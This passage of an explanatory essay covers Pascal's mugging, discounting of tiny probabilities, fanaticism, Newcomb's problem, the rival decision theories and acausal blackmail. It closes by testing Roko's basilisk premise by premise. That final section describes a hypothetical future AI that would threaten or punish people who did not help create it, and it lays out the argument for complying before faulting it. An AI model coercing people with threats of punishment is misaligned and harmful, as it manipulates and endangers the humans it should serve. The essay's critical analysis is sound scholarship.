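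Two philosophers have revived Bernoulli's idea. Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), argues that people who maximise expected utility will in some situations needlessly end up "poor and on death's door", and that we ought to discount very small probabilities to zero regardless of the stakes. Nicholas Smith's 2014 version is weaker. According to Kosonen, Smith holds that discounting is permissible but not required, and that when there are finitely many outcomes you could set the threshold below every relevant probability. Discounting with a threshold that low would not help against the mugger.

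Wherever the threshold lies, tiny differences in probability around it can have large effects on what you should choose. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives, at a probability one trillionth of a percent below the threshold, would be no better than a chance of creating a single life at a probability two trillionths of a percent higher. Just above the threshold, the original problem remains. In the table, someone who has hired three investigators is still exposed to a stranger who can name a bigger number, while someone who has hired a fourth can ignore him. You could make the change more gradual by shrinking probabilities just above the threshold, as Monton discusses, but Kosonen replies that larger stakes may make up for the reduction. You could also say that the threshold is vague, which is probably true of any threshold people would actually use. That makes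 the exact line less arbitrary, but still leaves some probabilities that you can't ignore and that a mugger can exploit.

The rule also depends on how you divide up the outcomes. Suppose you have a 50% chance of ten happy years. Those years could go in a vast number of slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, so if you count each way as a separate outcome, you will ignore them all. Similarly, the stranger could ruin you on any of a thousand days, and a p of 10⁻⁴ spread evenly over them gives each day a probability of 10⁻⁷. Describing the threat in more detail could then lead you to ignore it when you ought to take it seriously.

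Beckstead and Thomas suggest a repair they call tail discounting, though they don't endorse it. You rank the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignore an outcome at either end if the chance of getting something at least that extreme is below the threshold. All thousand ways of being ruined now fall at the bad end together, so you compare their total probability of 10⁻⁴ with the threshold. You still use the ignored outcomes to break ties, so if the stranger asks only for a nod and nodding has no downside, you should nod.

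Yoaav Isaacs argued in *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016) that people who ignore very small probabilities go wrong when they face a series of choices. For example, suppose somebody offers you 0.01 to accept a 5 × 10⁻⁷ chance of losing 100,000. If you ignore probabilities below 10⁻⁶, you take the money. After a million such offers, you collect 10,000 but have about a 39% chance of losing 100,000 at least once.

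According to Kosonen, Smith and Monton reply that you should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. That deals with the million offers, but it reopens the question of how to group choices. If you expect to meet a thousand muggers in your life, each with a 10⁻⁸ probability of telling the truth, you can ignore each of them separately. But the probability that at least one is telling the truth is about 10⁻⁵, which is above the threshold.

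### A money pump for discounters

Kosonen thinks discounters have a worse problem, which grouping similar choices doesn't solve. They are open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look attractive but together leave you worse off for certain. Gustafsson (2022) gives a simple case in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Suppose you prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If you start with A, you will swap it for C, swap C for B, and then pay a small sum to swap B for A, which leaves you with what you started with and less money.

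Kosonen's pump uses a discounting threshold of 0.02, which is absurdly high but keeps the numbers simple. She shows that the pump can also work with other thresholds. You hold a ticket that pays $1 with probability 0.98. With probability 0.02, you instead toss a fair coin, winning $1 on heads and losing $1 million on tails. Overall, you have a 0.99 chance of gaining $1 and a 0.01 chance of losing $1 million.

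If you get the coin toss, you will be free to swap it for nothing before the coin lands. But first, somebody offers to take away that freedom for a fee of one cent. You reason backwards, as in the letter game:

1. If it came to the coin toss, you would swap it for nothing, because a half chance of losing $1 million is far above your threshold.
2. So if you refuse to pay the cent, you really have a 0.98 chance of $1 and a 0.02 chance of nothing. That is worth 98 cents.
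3. If you pay, you have a 0.99 chance of ending up with 99 cents and a 0.01 chance of losing $1 million and a cent. You ignore the loss, because 0.01 is below your threshold, and value this at 99 cents.
4. You therefore pay.

You could have had the same gamble for free by keeping your freedom and not using it. However the coin lands, you are a cent poorer than if you had done that.

A discounter could resolve at the start not to swap, and keep to that plan. Kosonen objects that this means accepting a 50% chance of losing $1 million when he could walk away without losing anything. She thinks no reasonable view recommends that. Alternatively, he could judge each offer without thinking ahead. He would then avoid this pump, but he would still be vulnerable to a similar one with the offers rearranged.

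Kosonen's objection doesn't depend on anyone trying to exploit you. You would give up the swap even for free, locking yourself into a risk you would be desperate to escape if it came to the coin toss. She acknowledges that a discounter might say this begs the question, since he has already said that he ignores a 0.01 chance of disaster. But he still has to explain why he ignores a loss now that would determine his choice a moment later.

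This money pump doesn't work against someone who maximises bounded expected utility, because they satisfy all four axioms. It also gives the mugger's argument little support. Kosonen notes that people with unbounded utilities are open to money pumps too, because they violate versions of one of the axioms that cover infinitely many possibilities.

### The devil's 50,000 offers

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every rule for deciding, including any not yet proposed, must have at least one of three unattractive features. In their story, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil then offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999. When you accept, he offers 100 years at a probability 0.1% lower, and so on.

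| Deal | Years of happy life | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 |
| n | 10ⁿ | 0.999ⁿ |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | less than 10⁻²¹ |

Each deal looks much better than the one before, but if you accept them all, you will almost certainly die that night. You have three options:

- **Be reckless.** You accept that the last deal really is better than a certain year of life, and that for any sure thing, an arbitrarily tiny chance of something good enough is better. This is nearly the same as what other philosophers call fanaticism.
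- **Be timid.** You refuse one of the trades, even though it multiplies the payoff at the cost of a tiny drop in probability, and you would refuse it however large the payoff became.
- **Be intransitive.** You say that each deal is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first.

Both replies to the mugger are timid, in that you eventually stop trading if you accept either one. If no life is better than a billion happy years, you stop after the ninth trade, because the tenth lowers the probability and adds nothing you value. If you ignore probabilities below 10⁻⁶, you stop after trade 13,808, because the next trade would lower the probability below that threshold.

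The same chain works with losses. Suppose you would rather lose 1,000 for certain than face a 99.9% chance of losing 10,000, and would rather face that than a 99.8% chance of losing 100,000. If you continue to the end, you should prefer a certain loss of 1,000 to a chance of less than 10⁻²¹ of losing 10⁵⁰⁰⁰³, so you should certainly pay 50 to avoid that chance. The mugger has now reached his conclusion without using expected utility, so to answer him you have to explain where the chain fails as well as reject premise 4.

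Beckstead and Thomas try to show that breaking the rule has implausible consequences even when the probabilities are modest. Imagine you have a 0.1 chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An improved machine saves 10,000, but fails one time in a hundred and then saves only 999. That seems clearly better. The next machine has the same failure rate and saves 100,000, or 998 if it fails. After 1,000 such improvements, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives if it works and nobody if it fails. If each improvement is better than the last, a 0.099 chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives is better than a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000. Anyone who denies this has to reject at least one of the improvements, even though each multiplies the number saved by ten in 99 cases out of 100 and saves only one fewer person in the other.

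### The cost of being fanatical

If timidity is so implausible, one alternative is to accept fanaticism and pay the mugger. Beckstead and Thomas think our horror at fanaticism might be partly a mistake. We can't imagine such large numbers, and in real life we would suspect a trick or a hallucination, so our intuitions may not be about the simple cases the argument describes. But Beckstead and Thomas also find serious problems with fanaticism.

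A fanatic would value a St Petersburg ticket whose prizes are in units of utility, rather than dollars, above any finite prize. Suppose he holds one. Before either prize is known, giving up one unit to swap it for an identical ticket is plainly a mistake, since he would have the same chances and be one unit worse off. But once he knows what he has won, whatever it is, he will wish he could give up his winnings and the extra unit for a fresh ticket. Beckstead and Thomas show that similar problems affect every fanatical view that accepts some very plausible principles, whether or not it uses expected utility.

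They also prove, from similarly weak assumptions, that a fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any guaranteed finite reward. If some finite number of years of life would make a one-in-a-trillion chance worth taking, the same chance of living forever must be at least as good. Someone who pays a mugger whose stakes are finite is therefore committed to pursuing the infinite payoffs of Pascal's original wager, where a lack of evidence hardly matters.

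Some decision theorists limit utility mainly because infinite expected values are hard to handle. If the St Petersburg game has infinite value, so does a half chance of playing it, and the coin flip raised the same problem for Pascal's wager. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, argues that this is a technical problem with a technical solution. He uses the hyperreals, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite numbers of different sizes. If ω stands for the infinite sum 1 + 1 + 1 + …, the St Petersburg game is worth log₂(ω), rounded down, and a half chance of playing it is worth half that.

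Ord's method removes one argument for bounding utility, but it gives no reason to think the mugger is wrong. On his account, any ordinary positive chance of a reward worth ω still beats the St Petersburg game, and therefore any finite sum. To allow this, one of the axioms behind expected utility must be dropped or restated, and Ord thinks either is reasonable. His values also depend on the order of addition. If you add the St Petersburg payoffs toss by toss instead of by size, you get ω. For sums that swing between positive and negative, such as 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, it can be indeterminate whether the total is above zero. De Blanc's agent must add up infinitely many remote rewards and harms, so it could face a sum like that and might then have no determinate answer about whether to pay.

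A fanatic might appeal to the long run. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that when considering a whole series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse of us would want to maximise expected value consistently. This is persuasive for choices whose risks even out over a lifetime, but much less so for a mugging with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, because you could accept such offers every day of your life and almost certainly never receive anything.

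Kosonen illustrates this in a dialogue she calls "Pascal's Hell". Satan offers Pascal a coin toss. Heads means an unimaginably large number of happy planets, and tails means fifty years of agony for everyone on Earth, after which Satan will return with the same offer. The chance that the coin will land heads even once in 20 million tosses is less than one in a googolplex. Pascal accepts because the expected value is so high, and he will go on accepting for a billion years. In this case, refusing is almost certain to turn out best in the long run.

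### Being unsure about the rest of the world

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, tries to avoid fanaticism without choosing a cap or a threshold. He starts from a much weaker rule than premise 4, called stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it gives you at least as good a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a better chance. Tarsney proposes that you must reject an option only if another option dominates it.

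This rule alone decides very few cases. In the letter case, refusing gives you a better chance of losing nothing, but paying gives you a better chance of avoiding ruin. Neither option dominates the other, so the rule allows either, even if p is 0.5.

But suppose you care about the total value in the world and are very unsure how much there is apart from the effects of your choice, which Tarsney calls background uncertainty. This makes the overall outcomes of your options harder to tell apart. Tarsney proves that, with enough background uncertainty, an option with a higher expected value dominates its rival, but that more is needed when its advantage depends on a tiny probability of an extreme payoff. You would then have to maximise expected value in most ordinary cases, but could often turn down the mugger.

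For the letter, we can work out the condition exactly. If the threatened loss is N, paying dominates refusing only if

P(background value is between x and x + 50) ≤ p × P(background value is between x and x + N)

for every x. The probability on the right can't be more than 1, however large N is. So you are never required to pay unless your uncertainty is so spread out that no stretch of 50 units has a probability above p. When p is 0.001, your uncertainty has to extend over at least 50,000 units. After five fruitless searches it has to extend over at least 5 billion. A lack of evidence therefore counts again, and a bigger threat can't make up for it.

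Tarsney's rule works like a discounting threshold, except that the threshold depends on how uncertain you are instead of on an arbitrary choice. That is an advantage, but it can also make the threshold very low. Someone who counts all the value in the universe could easily be unsure of the total by far more than 5 billion units, and might still have to pay. The rule also only *permits* you to refuse, so someone who hands over his wallet at odds of 10⁻¹⁶ has made no mistake either.

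Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) uses background uncertainty to argue for accepting long shots. Wilkinson considers someone who rejects a long shot but is unsure how much good and bad happened in ancient India. With the right sort of uncertainty, the long shot becomes stochastically dominant, so she has to accept it. Yet if she learned exactly what had happened, she would reject it again, *whatever* she had learned. It seems absurd that she should accept a gamble while knowing that any possible discovery about ancient India would make her refuse it. Wilkinson thinks it is more reasonable to favour the long shot in both cases.

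Kosonen sets out the argument with three premises. The first is stochastic dominance. The second is that adding the same fixed background to two options never changes which is better. The third is that an option can't be better now if you know that you wouldn't think it better whatever you learned. Together they imply fanaticism, but Kosonen also sets out a result that the first and third imply that fanaticism is false. The fanatic with the St Petersburg ticket shows why. Keeping his ticket is better than paying to swap it, yet he knows that he will think otherwise once he learns what it pays, whatever the amount. The three premises therefore can't all be true, so the argument is valid but unsound. It still shows that Wilkinson's opponents must give up something attractive, though Wilkinson must do so too.

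One reply is to stop expecting a decision rule that works in every case. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a blog post written in response to Beckstead and Thomas, compares decision theory to a tool that people did without for almost all of history, and argues that it isn't irrational to set it aside when it leads to paradox. This allows you to ignore the mugger, and many people probably do something like it already. But the stranger's first letter threatened a loss of 100,000 and his later one a loss of 10¹², and someone who multiplied the loss by its probability in the first case needs a reason not to do so in the second. If their only reason is that they dislike the answer, they can't give a neighbour who is about to pay a reason not to.

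## How a threat might work without causal contact

The letter-writer and Pascal's mugger both have to contact their victims. Some decision theorists think a threat could work without any message, because each side could figure out what the other would do. This supposed threat is called acausal extortion. The idea comes from a puzzle about prediction that involves no threat.

### Newcomb's problem

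The physicist William Newcomb devised what is now called Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already guessed what you will do. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both.

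| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39% favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and 31% favoured taking one. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares three decision theories. Under all three, you should maximise expected utility, but each uses different probabilities to calculate it.

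Under causal decision theory (CDT), you choose the act that causes the best expected results. Nothing you do now can change what is in the opaque box, so it has the same probability q of being full whichever act you choose. Taking only the opaque box is worth q × 1,000,000, and taking both is worth q × 1,000,000 + 1,000, so under CDT you should take both, whatever q is.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the act that would be the best news. Learning that you had taken one box would make it 99% likely that the box was full, and learning that you had taken both would make it 1% likely:

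- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

You should therefore take one box.

Functional decision theory (FDT) treats your decision as the output of a procedure. The predictor has a model of that procedure, so if you imagine the procedure giving a different output, you should imagine her prediction changing too. The expected payoffs are again 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for two, so under FDT you should take one box. EDT uses every correlation between your act and the world, while FDT uses only those that exist because something depends on your decision procedure.

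### Playing against a copy of yourself

Yudkowsky and Soares use a version of the prisoner's dilemma to explain how a prediction made yesterday can depend on a choice you make today. You play against an exact psychological copy of yourself, in separate rooms and with no way to communicate. If you both cooperate, you each get 1,000,000. If you both defect, you each get 1,000. If only one of you defects, the defector gets 1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

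Under CDT, you defect, because your choice has no effect on your copy's and defecting pays 1,000 more whatever she does. She reasons the same way, so you each leave with 1,000. Under EDT and FDT, you both cooperate and each leave with a million.

The two choices are linked even though neither causes the other. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the players to two working calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one shows 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, you can be almost sure the other will too, though no signal passes between them. They call this link subjunctive dependence. It differs from a coincidence, such as both calculators being pink, because if you had bought a green one, the other would still be pink.

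Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an alien civilisation could discover arithmetic independently and build a calculator that gave the same answer as one on Earth. Shared history might explain why calculators on Earth agree, but it could not explain this match. If decision procedures are like arithmetic in this respect, two agents who have never had contact could still have linked choices.

### Choosing a policy

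Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. Under UDT, you choose a policy, which specifies what you would do after each possible observation, instead of choosing an act when you reach a decision. You follow the policy that looked best before you observed anything. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes FDT as a generalisation of UDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies.

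Suppose you are dying in the desert, and death would be as bad for you as losing 1,000,000. A driver offers to take you to the city if you promise to pay her 1,000 when you get there. She can't enforce the promise, but she detects lies 99% of the time. Once you are in the city, paying gains you nothing, so you would keep the money if you followed either causal decision theory (CDT) or evidential decision theory (EDT). Because you know this in the desert, you can't honestly promise to pay, and she will probably leave you behind.

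Judged in advance, a policy of paying has an expected loss of 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990. A policy of keeping the money has an expected loss of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Therefore, under UDT you pay, even though you are already safe.

The same reasoning can support refusing a blackmailer. If he threatens only people he expects to pay, and he can tell that you would refuse, he has no reason to threaten you. You don't have to announce your policy if he can work it out for himself.

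### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer with information that incriminates both her and you. She has written a program that will publish it unless you send her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of you $1,000,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts people perfectly and runs the program only if she predicts that you will pay. You then learn by letter that the program is running.

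Under CDT and EDT, you pay because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can predict this, so she runs the program. If you followed either theory and had the chance beforehand, you would pay for a device that forced you to refuse.

Under FDT, you compare what would happen for each possible output of your decision procedure. If the output were "pay", she would run the program and you would lose 1,000. If it were "refuse", she would never run the program and you would lose nothing. You should therefore refuse, and UDT gives the same answer.

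The case for refusing depends on the blackmailer being extremely good at telling who would refuse. If she mistakes nine refusers in 10,000 for payers, a policy of refusing has an expected loss of 900, which is better than paying 1,000. But if she misjudges one in a hundred, as the predictor in Newcomb's problem does, refusing has an expected loss of 10,000, and under FDT you should pay. The break-even rate is one in a thousand.

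### XOR blackmail

In a second case, you have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you 1,000,000. A predictor who is known to be honest finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how you would respond to a letter demanding 1,000. She sends the letter only if *exactly one* of these statements is true:

1. You have no termites, and you will pay.
2. You have termites, and you will not pay.

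She explains this rule in the letter. The name comes from "exclusive or", the logical term for exactly one of two things being true. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of termites is 0.1 before any letter arrives and that she predicts perfectly.

| | Your policy is to pay | Your policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No termites (0.9) | Letter arrives, you lose 1,000 | No letter, you lose nothing |
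| Termites (0.1) | No letter, you lose 1,000,000 | Letter arrives, you lose 1,000,000 |
| Expected loss | 100,900 | 100,000 |

Under UDT, you should refuse because a policy of refusing is better by 900. You should also refuse under FDT, because your procedure's output affects whether you get the letter but not whether you have termites. Under CDT, you should refuse because whether you have termites is already settled, and paying would only cost you another 1,000.

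Under EDT, you pay. Once you have the letter, learning that you had paid would mean that you had no termites and had lost only 1,000, whereas learning that you had refused would mean that you had lost 1,000,000. Soares and Levinstein regard this as a fatal flaw in the theory, because you would be paying for good news about your house without improving it.

For someone who refuses to pay, the letter raises the probability of termites from 0.1 to 1, but it gives no reason to pay. Premise 2 of the threat argument is that complying removes the risk, and that is false here. You can therefore have overwhelming evidence of a danger and still reject the argument for paying.

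| | Newcomb's problem | Exact copy | Mechanical blackmail | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | Defect | Pay | Refuse |
| EDT | One box | Cooperate | Pay | Pay |
| FDT and UDT | One box | Cooperate | Refuse | Refuse |

### Should you still refuse once you have the letter?

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says he thinks FDT gives insane advice about blackmail. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you are certain never to face anything similar again. The blackmailer predicts people very well but not perfectly. Under FDT, you refuse to pay because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that this is irrelevant once you are being blackmailed, because avoiding blackmail is no longer an option.

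Yudkowsky and Soares accept that someone following FDT would refuse even while holding the letter and knowing that the blackmailer had made a mistake. They think you should be the kind of agent who does this, because such agents lose less on average. If a blackmailer wrongly threatens nine out of 10,000 people who refuse to pay, the group loses 9,000,000, while 10,000 people who pay lose 10,000,000. But each of the nine would have been 999,000 better off paying.

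Both sides can accept these figures. They disagree about whether to judge a decision by how well it works for someone in your position or by how well the policy behind it works for everyone who might have ended up there. Schwarz says that neither side can prove its answer from neutral premises. He also points out that the best policy depends on the environment, since someone might set out to punish people who follow FDT.

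A commenter called dxu, defending FDT, replied that Schwarz had assumed too much about who "you" are. To decide whether to threaten you, the blackmailer has to consider what you would do if you received the letter. The person reasoning about the letter could therefore be the real you or a hypothetical you in the blackmailer's prediction. If you would refuse, that person is probably the hypothetical you. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

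His answer is convincing if the blackmailer looks you up in a table of statistics, because a table doesn't think about whether to pay, but it is less convincing if she runs a detailed simulation of you that has the same thoughts you do.

Schwarz also offers a way to get the benefits of refusing without FDT. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in would refuse under CDT too, because refusing would be the better outcome for them. A blackmailer who knew this would leave them alone. This resembles Kavka's suggestion that a person who wants to make credible threats could try to become someone who would carry them out.

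Another problem is that FDT requires you to imagine your decision procedure having an output that it doesn't have. If the procedure is a mathematical function, this is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 is 3159. Schwarz points out that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so we need an account of which consequences to consider. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no satisfactory account and call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. In simple cases they can stipulate what depends on your decision, but there is no general method for working this out when the blackmailer is real.

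*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* observes that many people in the rationalist community, where the theory developed, take it very seriously, while academic decision theorists do not. Anyone whose argument relies on the theory therefore needs to defend it as well as the case for the threat.

### Commitment races

Refusing works in mechanical blackmail because the blackmailer responds to your policy. But she could instead adopt a policy of running the program against everyone, whatever she predicted they would do. Refusing would then cost you $1,000,000 and paying would cost you $1,000, so under FDT you would pay.

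We can see the problem in the game with the letter-writer. Suppose he can bind himself to punish refusal, as he did earlier with a deposit, and you can bind yourself to refuse. His payoff comes first in each cell.

| | You stay flexible | You bind yourself to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| He stays flexible | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| He binds himself to punish | +50, −50 | −500, −100,000 |

If you commit to refusing before the threatener commits to carrying out his threat, and he sees this, he will stay flexible and you will lose nothing. You will give in if he commits first and you see it. You each have a reason to commit before the other, which creates a commitment race. If you both commit without seeing what the other has done, you get the worst outcome for both of you.

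When agents can predict each other, acting first doesn't necessarily win. The stranger could resolve to punish everyone who refuses, without considering how you would respond. If you predict this and adjust to it, you will pay. But you could also resolve to refuse without considering what he will do, and then he should adjust to you. Each of you does better if the other adjusts, so you are both tempted to commit before thinking the situation through.

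Victims still have some reason to refuse, because punishing them also hurts the blackmailer. In mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer gains 1,000 from each person who pays and loses 1,000,000 whenever someone refuses. Blackmailing everyone would be profitable only if fewer than one person in 1,001 refused, so a few stubborn people would make it a bad policy. That should stop a blackmailer who considers her victims' policies, but not one who committed herself without considering them.

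Refusing is therefore not a proven solution to extortion, because it is the best policy against a blackmailer who accurately predicts your refusal and responds to it, but disastrous against one who is bound to punish you anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares say that choosing policies instead of acts seems to matter only in dilemmas involving several agents, and they set the difference aside in their paper.

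### Could you be the prediction?

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, take up the possibility that the person making the choice is a simulation. Suppose Newcomb's predictor simulates you to find out what you will do, and you can't tell whether you are the simulation. If you are, taking one box *causes* her to put the million in the box. If you are the real person, it costs you 1,000. Giving each possibility a probability of 0.5, taking one box is better by

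0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500

so you should take one box even under CDT.

Cooper and colleagues ask whether this method always works. They model whatever depends on your choice as if it contained simulations of you, and assign a probability to your being each one. They prove that under certain conditions CDT then permits the policy that looks best in advance, though it may permit others too. One condition is that the other agents' behaviour changes smoothly as you change your probability of choosing each act. In some cases where their behaviour jumps, no reasonable way of assigning the simulation probabilities always makes CDT compatible with the best policy.

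Even when causal decision theory (CDT) permits the best policy, it may also permit worse ones. One example is mechanical blackmail by a blackmailer who simulates you perfectly. If you are sure that every version of you would refuse, the real you will never get the letter. So if you are reading it, you must be the simulation, and refusing prevents the blackmail. If you instead expect every version of you to pay, there is an even chance that you are the real one. Refusing would then cost 999,000 if you are real and save only 1,000 if you are not, so under CDT you should pay. Either policy therefore makes sense under CDT if you already expect to follow it.

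### How real predictors work

The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that the debate has gone on so long because philosophers rarely say how the predictor makes her predictions. She doesn't need to be nearly perfect. With these payoffs, EDT favours taking one box whenever her accuracy is above 50.05%, because then

R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

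where R is her accuracy. Somebody with enough money could achieve that today by recording how different groups of people choose.

Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where the predictor is right 80% of the time. She might base her predictions on church membership, library loans or bowling scores. Your upbringing may have influenced both your library loans and how you approach the choice of boxes, so your choice is evidence about her prediction. But changing your mind now won't change what you borrowed years ago. Neal concludes that you should take both boxes.

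He makes the point clearer with a version in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everybody, based on what most people do. Either everyone's opaque box is full or everyone's is empty, so people who take both boxes always leave 1,000 richer than people who take one. But if you see yourself as typical, your choice is still evidence about what most people do, and so about what is in the box.

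Neal thinks that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts, which is beyond present technology and may never be possible. If a predictor could run such a simulation, and the simulation would be conscious, the participant couldn't tell whether they were the simulation. Neal agrees that the participant should then take one box.

If a blackmailer chooses you because people in your profession usually pay, your decision to refuse has no influence on whether she chose you. A defender of functional decision theory (FDT) could accept this, because the theory counts only predictions that depend on your decision procedure. But if she chooses people who have read about FDT, and they all reason about blackmail in much the same way, it isn't obvious whether her prediction depends on your procedure or only on theirs.

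### What would count as evidence

Now suppose that the threatener can't contact you at all. For his threat to influence you, at least three things have to be true:

- You can work out that he might exist, what he would want and what he would do if you refused.
- He can predict whether working this out would change what you do.
- He would have a reason to punish you, although by then punishing you couldn't change what you had done.

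These are claims about how agents reason and how well they can predict each other. A threatener who predicts well would threaten only people who comply, so finding nobody he has punished is hardly evidence against these claims. It would be more useful to know how much he could learn about you, whether he would simulate your reasoning or rely on statistics, and whether he would give up if he predicted you would refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that computer programs are easier to copy than human brains and often easier to predict, so the answers may differ for programs and people.

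The letter-writer loses money if more than one in eleven of his targets refuse, so if most people would refuse and he can't reliably tell who would pay, he has no reason to make the threat. A threatener who has never met you would have to predict whether you would pay without a reply from you, and you would have to predict his demand without a letter from him. A lack of evidence that such predictions are possible can therefore weaken the argument, even when a lack of victims does not.

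## Roko's basilisk, premise by premise

Roko's basilisk is the best-known supposed threat from an agent that can't contact you. A user called Roko posted the argument in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. It is named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument was supposed to put you in danger.

### What Roko argued

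Yudkowsky had suggested that a superintelligent AI should pursue what humanity would want on reflection, which he called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Roko reasoned that such an AI would want people to create it as soon as possible, because it would do so much good. It might therefore have a policy of punishing anyone who had known about threats to humanity's survival but had not spent all their disposable income on reducing them. People who had thought about this argument would be in the most danger, since they were the most likely to work out what the AI would do. Roko admitted that this would be unjust, but called it "oh-so-very utilitarian".

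Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind, not that people should hand over their money. A commenter called Gerard objected that threats of torture would make people storm Yudkowsky's research institute with pitchforks instead of donating to it. Roko replied that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks" and wanted the institute to choose a different goal for its AI.

Rob Bensinger describes this exchange in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*. He thinks many writers got the argument backwards because they confused "if P, then Q" with "P, therefore Q". Someone who says "if P, then Q" may think Q is false and want you to reject P. Roko argued roughly that if CEV were a good goal, an AI that had it would not torture people for failing to donate. Roko thought it would torture them, so he concluded that CEV was not a good goal. This argument is valid, but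 it doesn't support obeying the AI. Bensinger complains that websites described the basilisk as a way to get people to donate but didn't name anyone who had used it that way.

He also says that other LessWrong users promptly rejected Roko's claims. But Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the topic for several years, which led outsiders to assume that LessWrong users believed the argument. Yudkowsky later explained that he had thought Roko's version was obviously wrong, but deleted the post because he worried that some variant might work and because nobody could benefit from reading about it. If he would have deleted the post whether or not he believed the argument, the deletion is hardly evidence that the threat is real.

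Some people find the argument frightening. Raemon (2023) writes in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* that about once a month the site's moderators get a new user who is worried about the basilisk or something like it.

### Alice and Bob

The mechanism is easiest to see when both sides know far more than we do. Alice is alive now, and Bob is a program that is certain to run in the future. Alice has read Bob's source code, so she knows he will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she doesn't. This gives her a reason to leave the money, even though Bob doesn't exist yet and has never sent her a message.

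Whether Bob would punish her depends on how he makes decisions. If he follows causal decision theory (CDT), he will see that Alice's choice is in the past and that punishing her would waste effort. Alice can see this in his code, so she keeps her money.

But if Bob follows updateless decision theory (UDT), or timeless decision theory (TDT), an earlier theory of Yudkowsky's, he can have a reason to punish people who don't pay, even though punishing them can't change the past. Alice predicted his decision by working through his code, so her prediction and his decision are linked in the same way as the choices of two copies of one person in the prisoner's dilemma. If his code led to punishment, she would have predicted it and paid.

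Alice is certain that Bob will exist, and she knows exactly how he will decide. Roko's argument is supposed to work on people who don't know whether any particular future AI will exist or how it would decide.

### The argument for complying

Although Roko didn't argue for complying with the AI, other people have worried that they should. Their reasoning goes something like this:

1. A powerful agent that would want to have been created may come to exist.
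2. It would gain from a policy of punishing people who foresaw it and did not help create it.
3. It would carry out this policy, although by then it could not change what those people had done.
4. People alive now can model the agent well enough for its policy to influence them.
5. Helping is a better response than refusing.
6. Therefore, you ought to help.

The argument is valid if we add the premise that you ought to choose the better response. But the conclusion then follows from that premise and premise 5 alone. The first four premises only support premise 5, and they don't entail it. Even if all four are true, helping might be worse than the punishment you could expect, refusing might make the policy pointless, or a different agent might punish you for helping.

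Anyone who infers the conclusion from the first four premises alone has therefore made a mistake in reasoning, and you can point this out without knowing anything about AI. Someone who gives separate reasons for premise 5 avoids this mistake, so we have to examine the premises themselves.

### Would the agent gain anything?

Premise 1 is only that a certain kind of agent *may* exist one day. Nobody has ever met such an agent or one of its victims, but we would expect that today whether or not one was coming. This absence of evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it barely lowers the premise's probability. Anyone making the argument still needs a positive reason to expect an agent that would want to have been created and would punish people for not helping.

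Roko thought an AI with humane goals would do this. Yudkowsky replied that torture and blackmail go against ordinary human values, so an AI that pursued those values wouldn't torture or blackmail anyone. This is evidence against premise 2, and strong evidence if the AI is the one Roko described.

In April 2026 a LessWrong user posted a defence of a version of the argument that drops CEV. The user had earlier asked the site for one clear reason not to worry and found none of the many answers conclusive. In the new version, the AI can have almost any goal, as long as it needs to exist to achieve that goal. Other users voted the post down to a score of −8.

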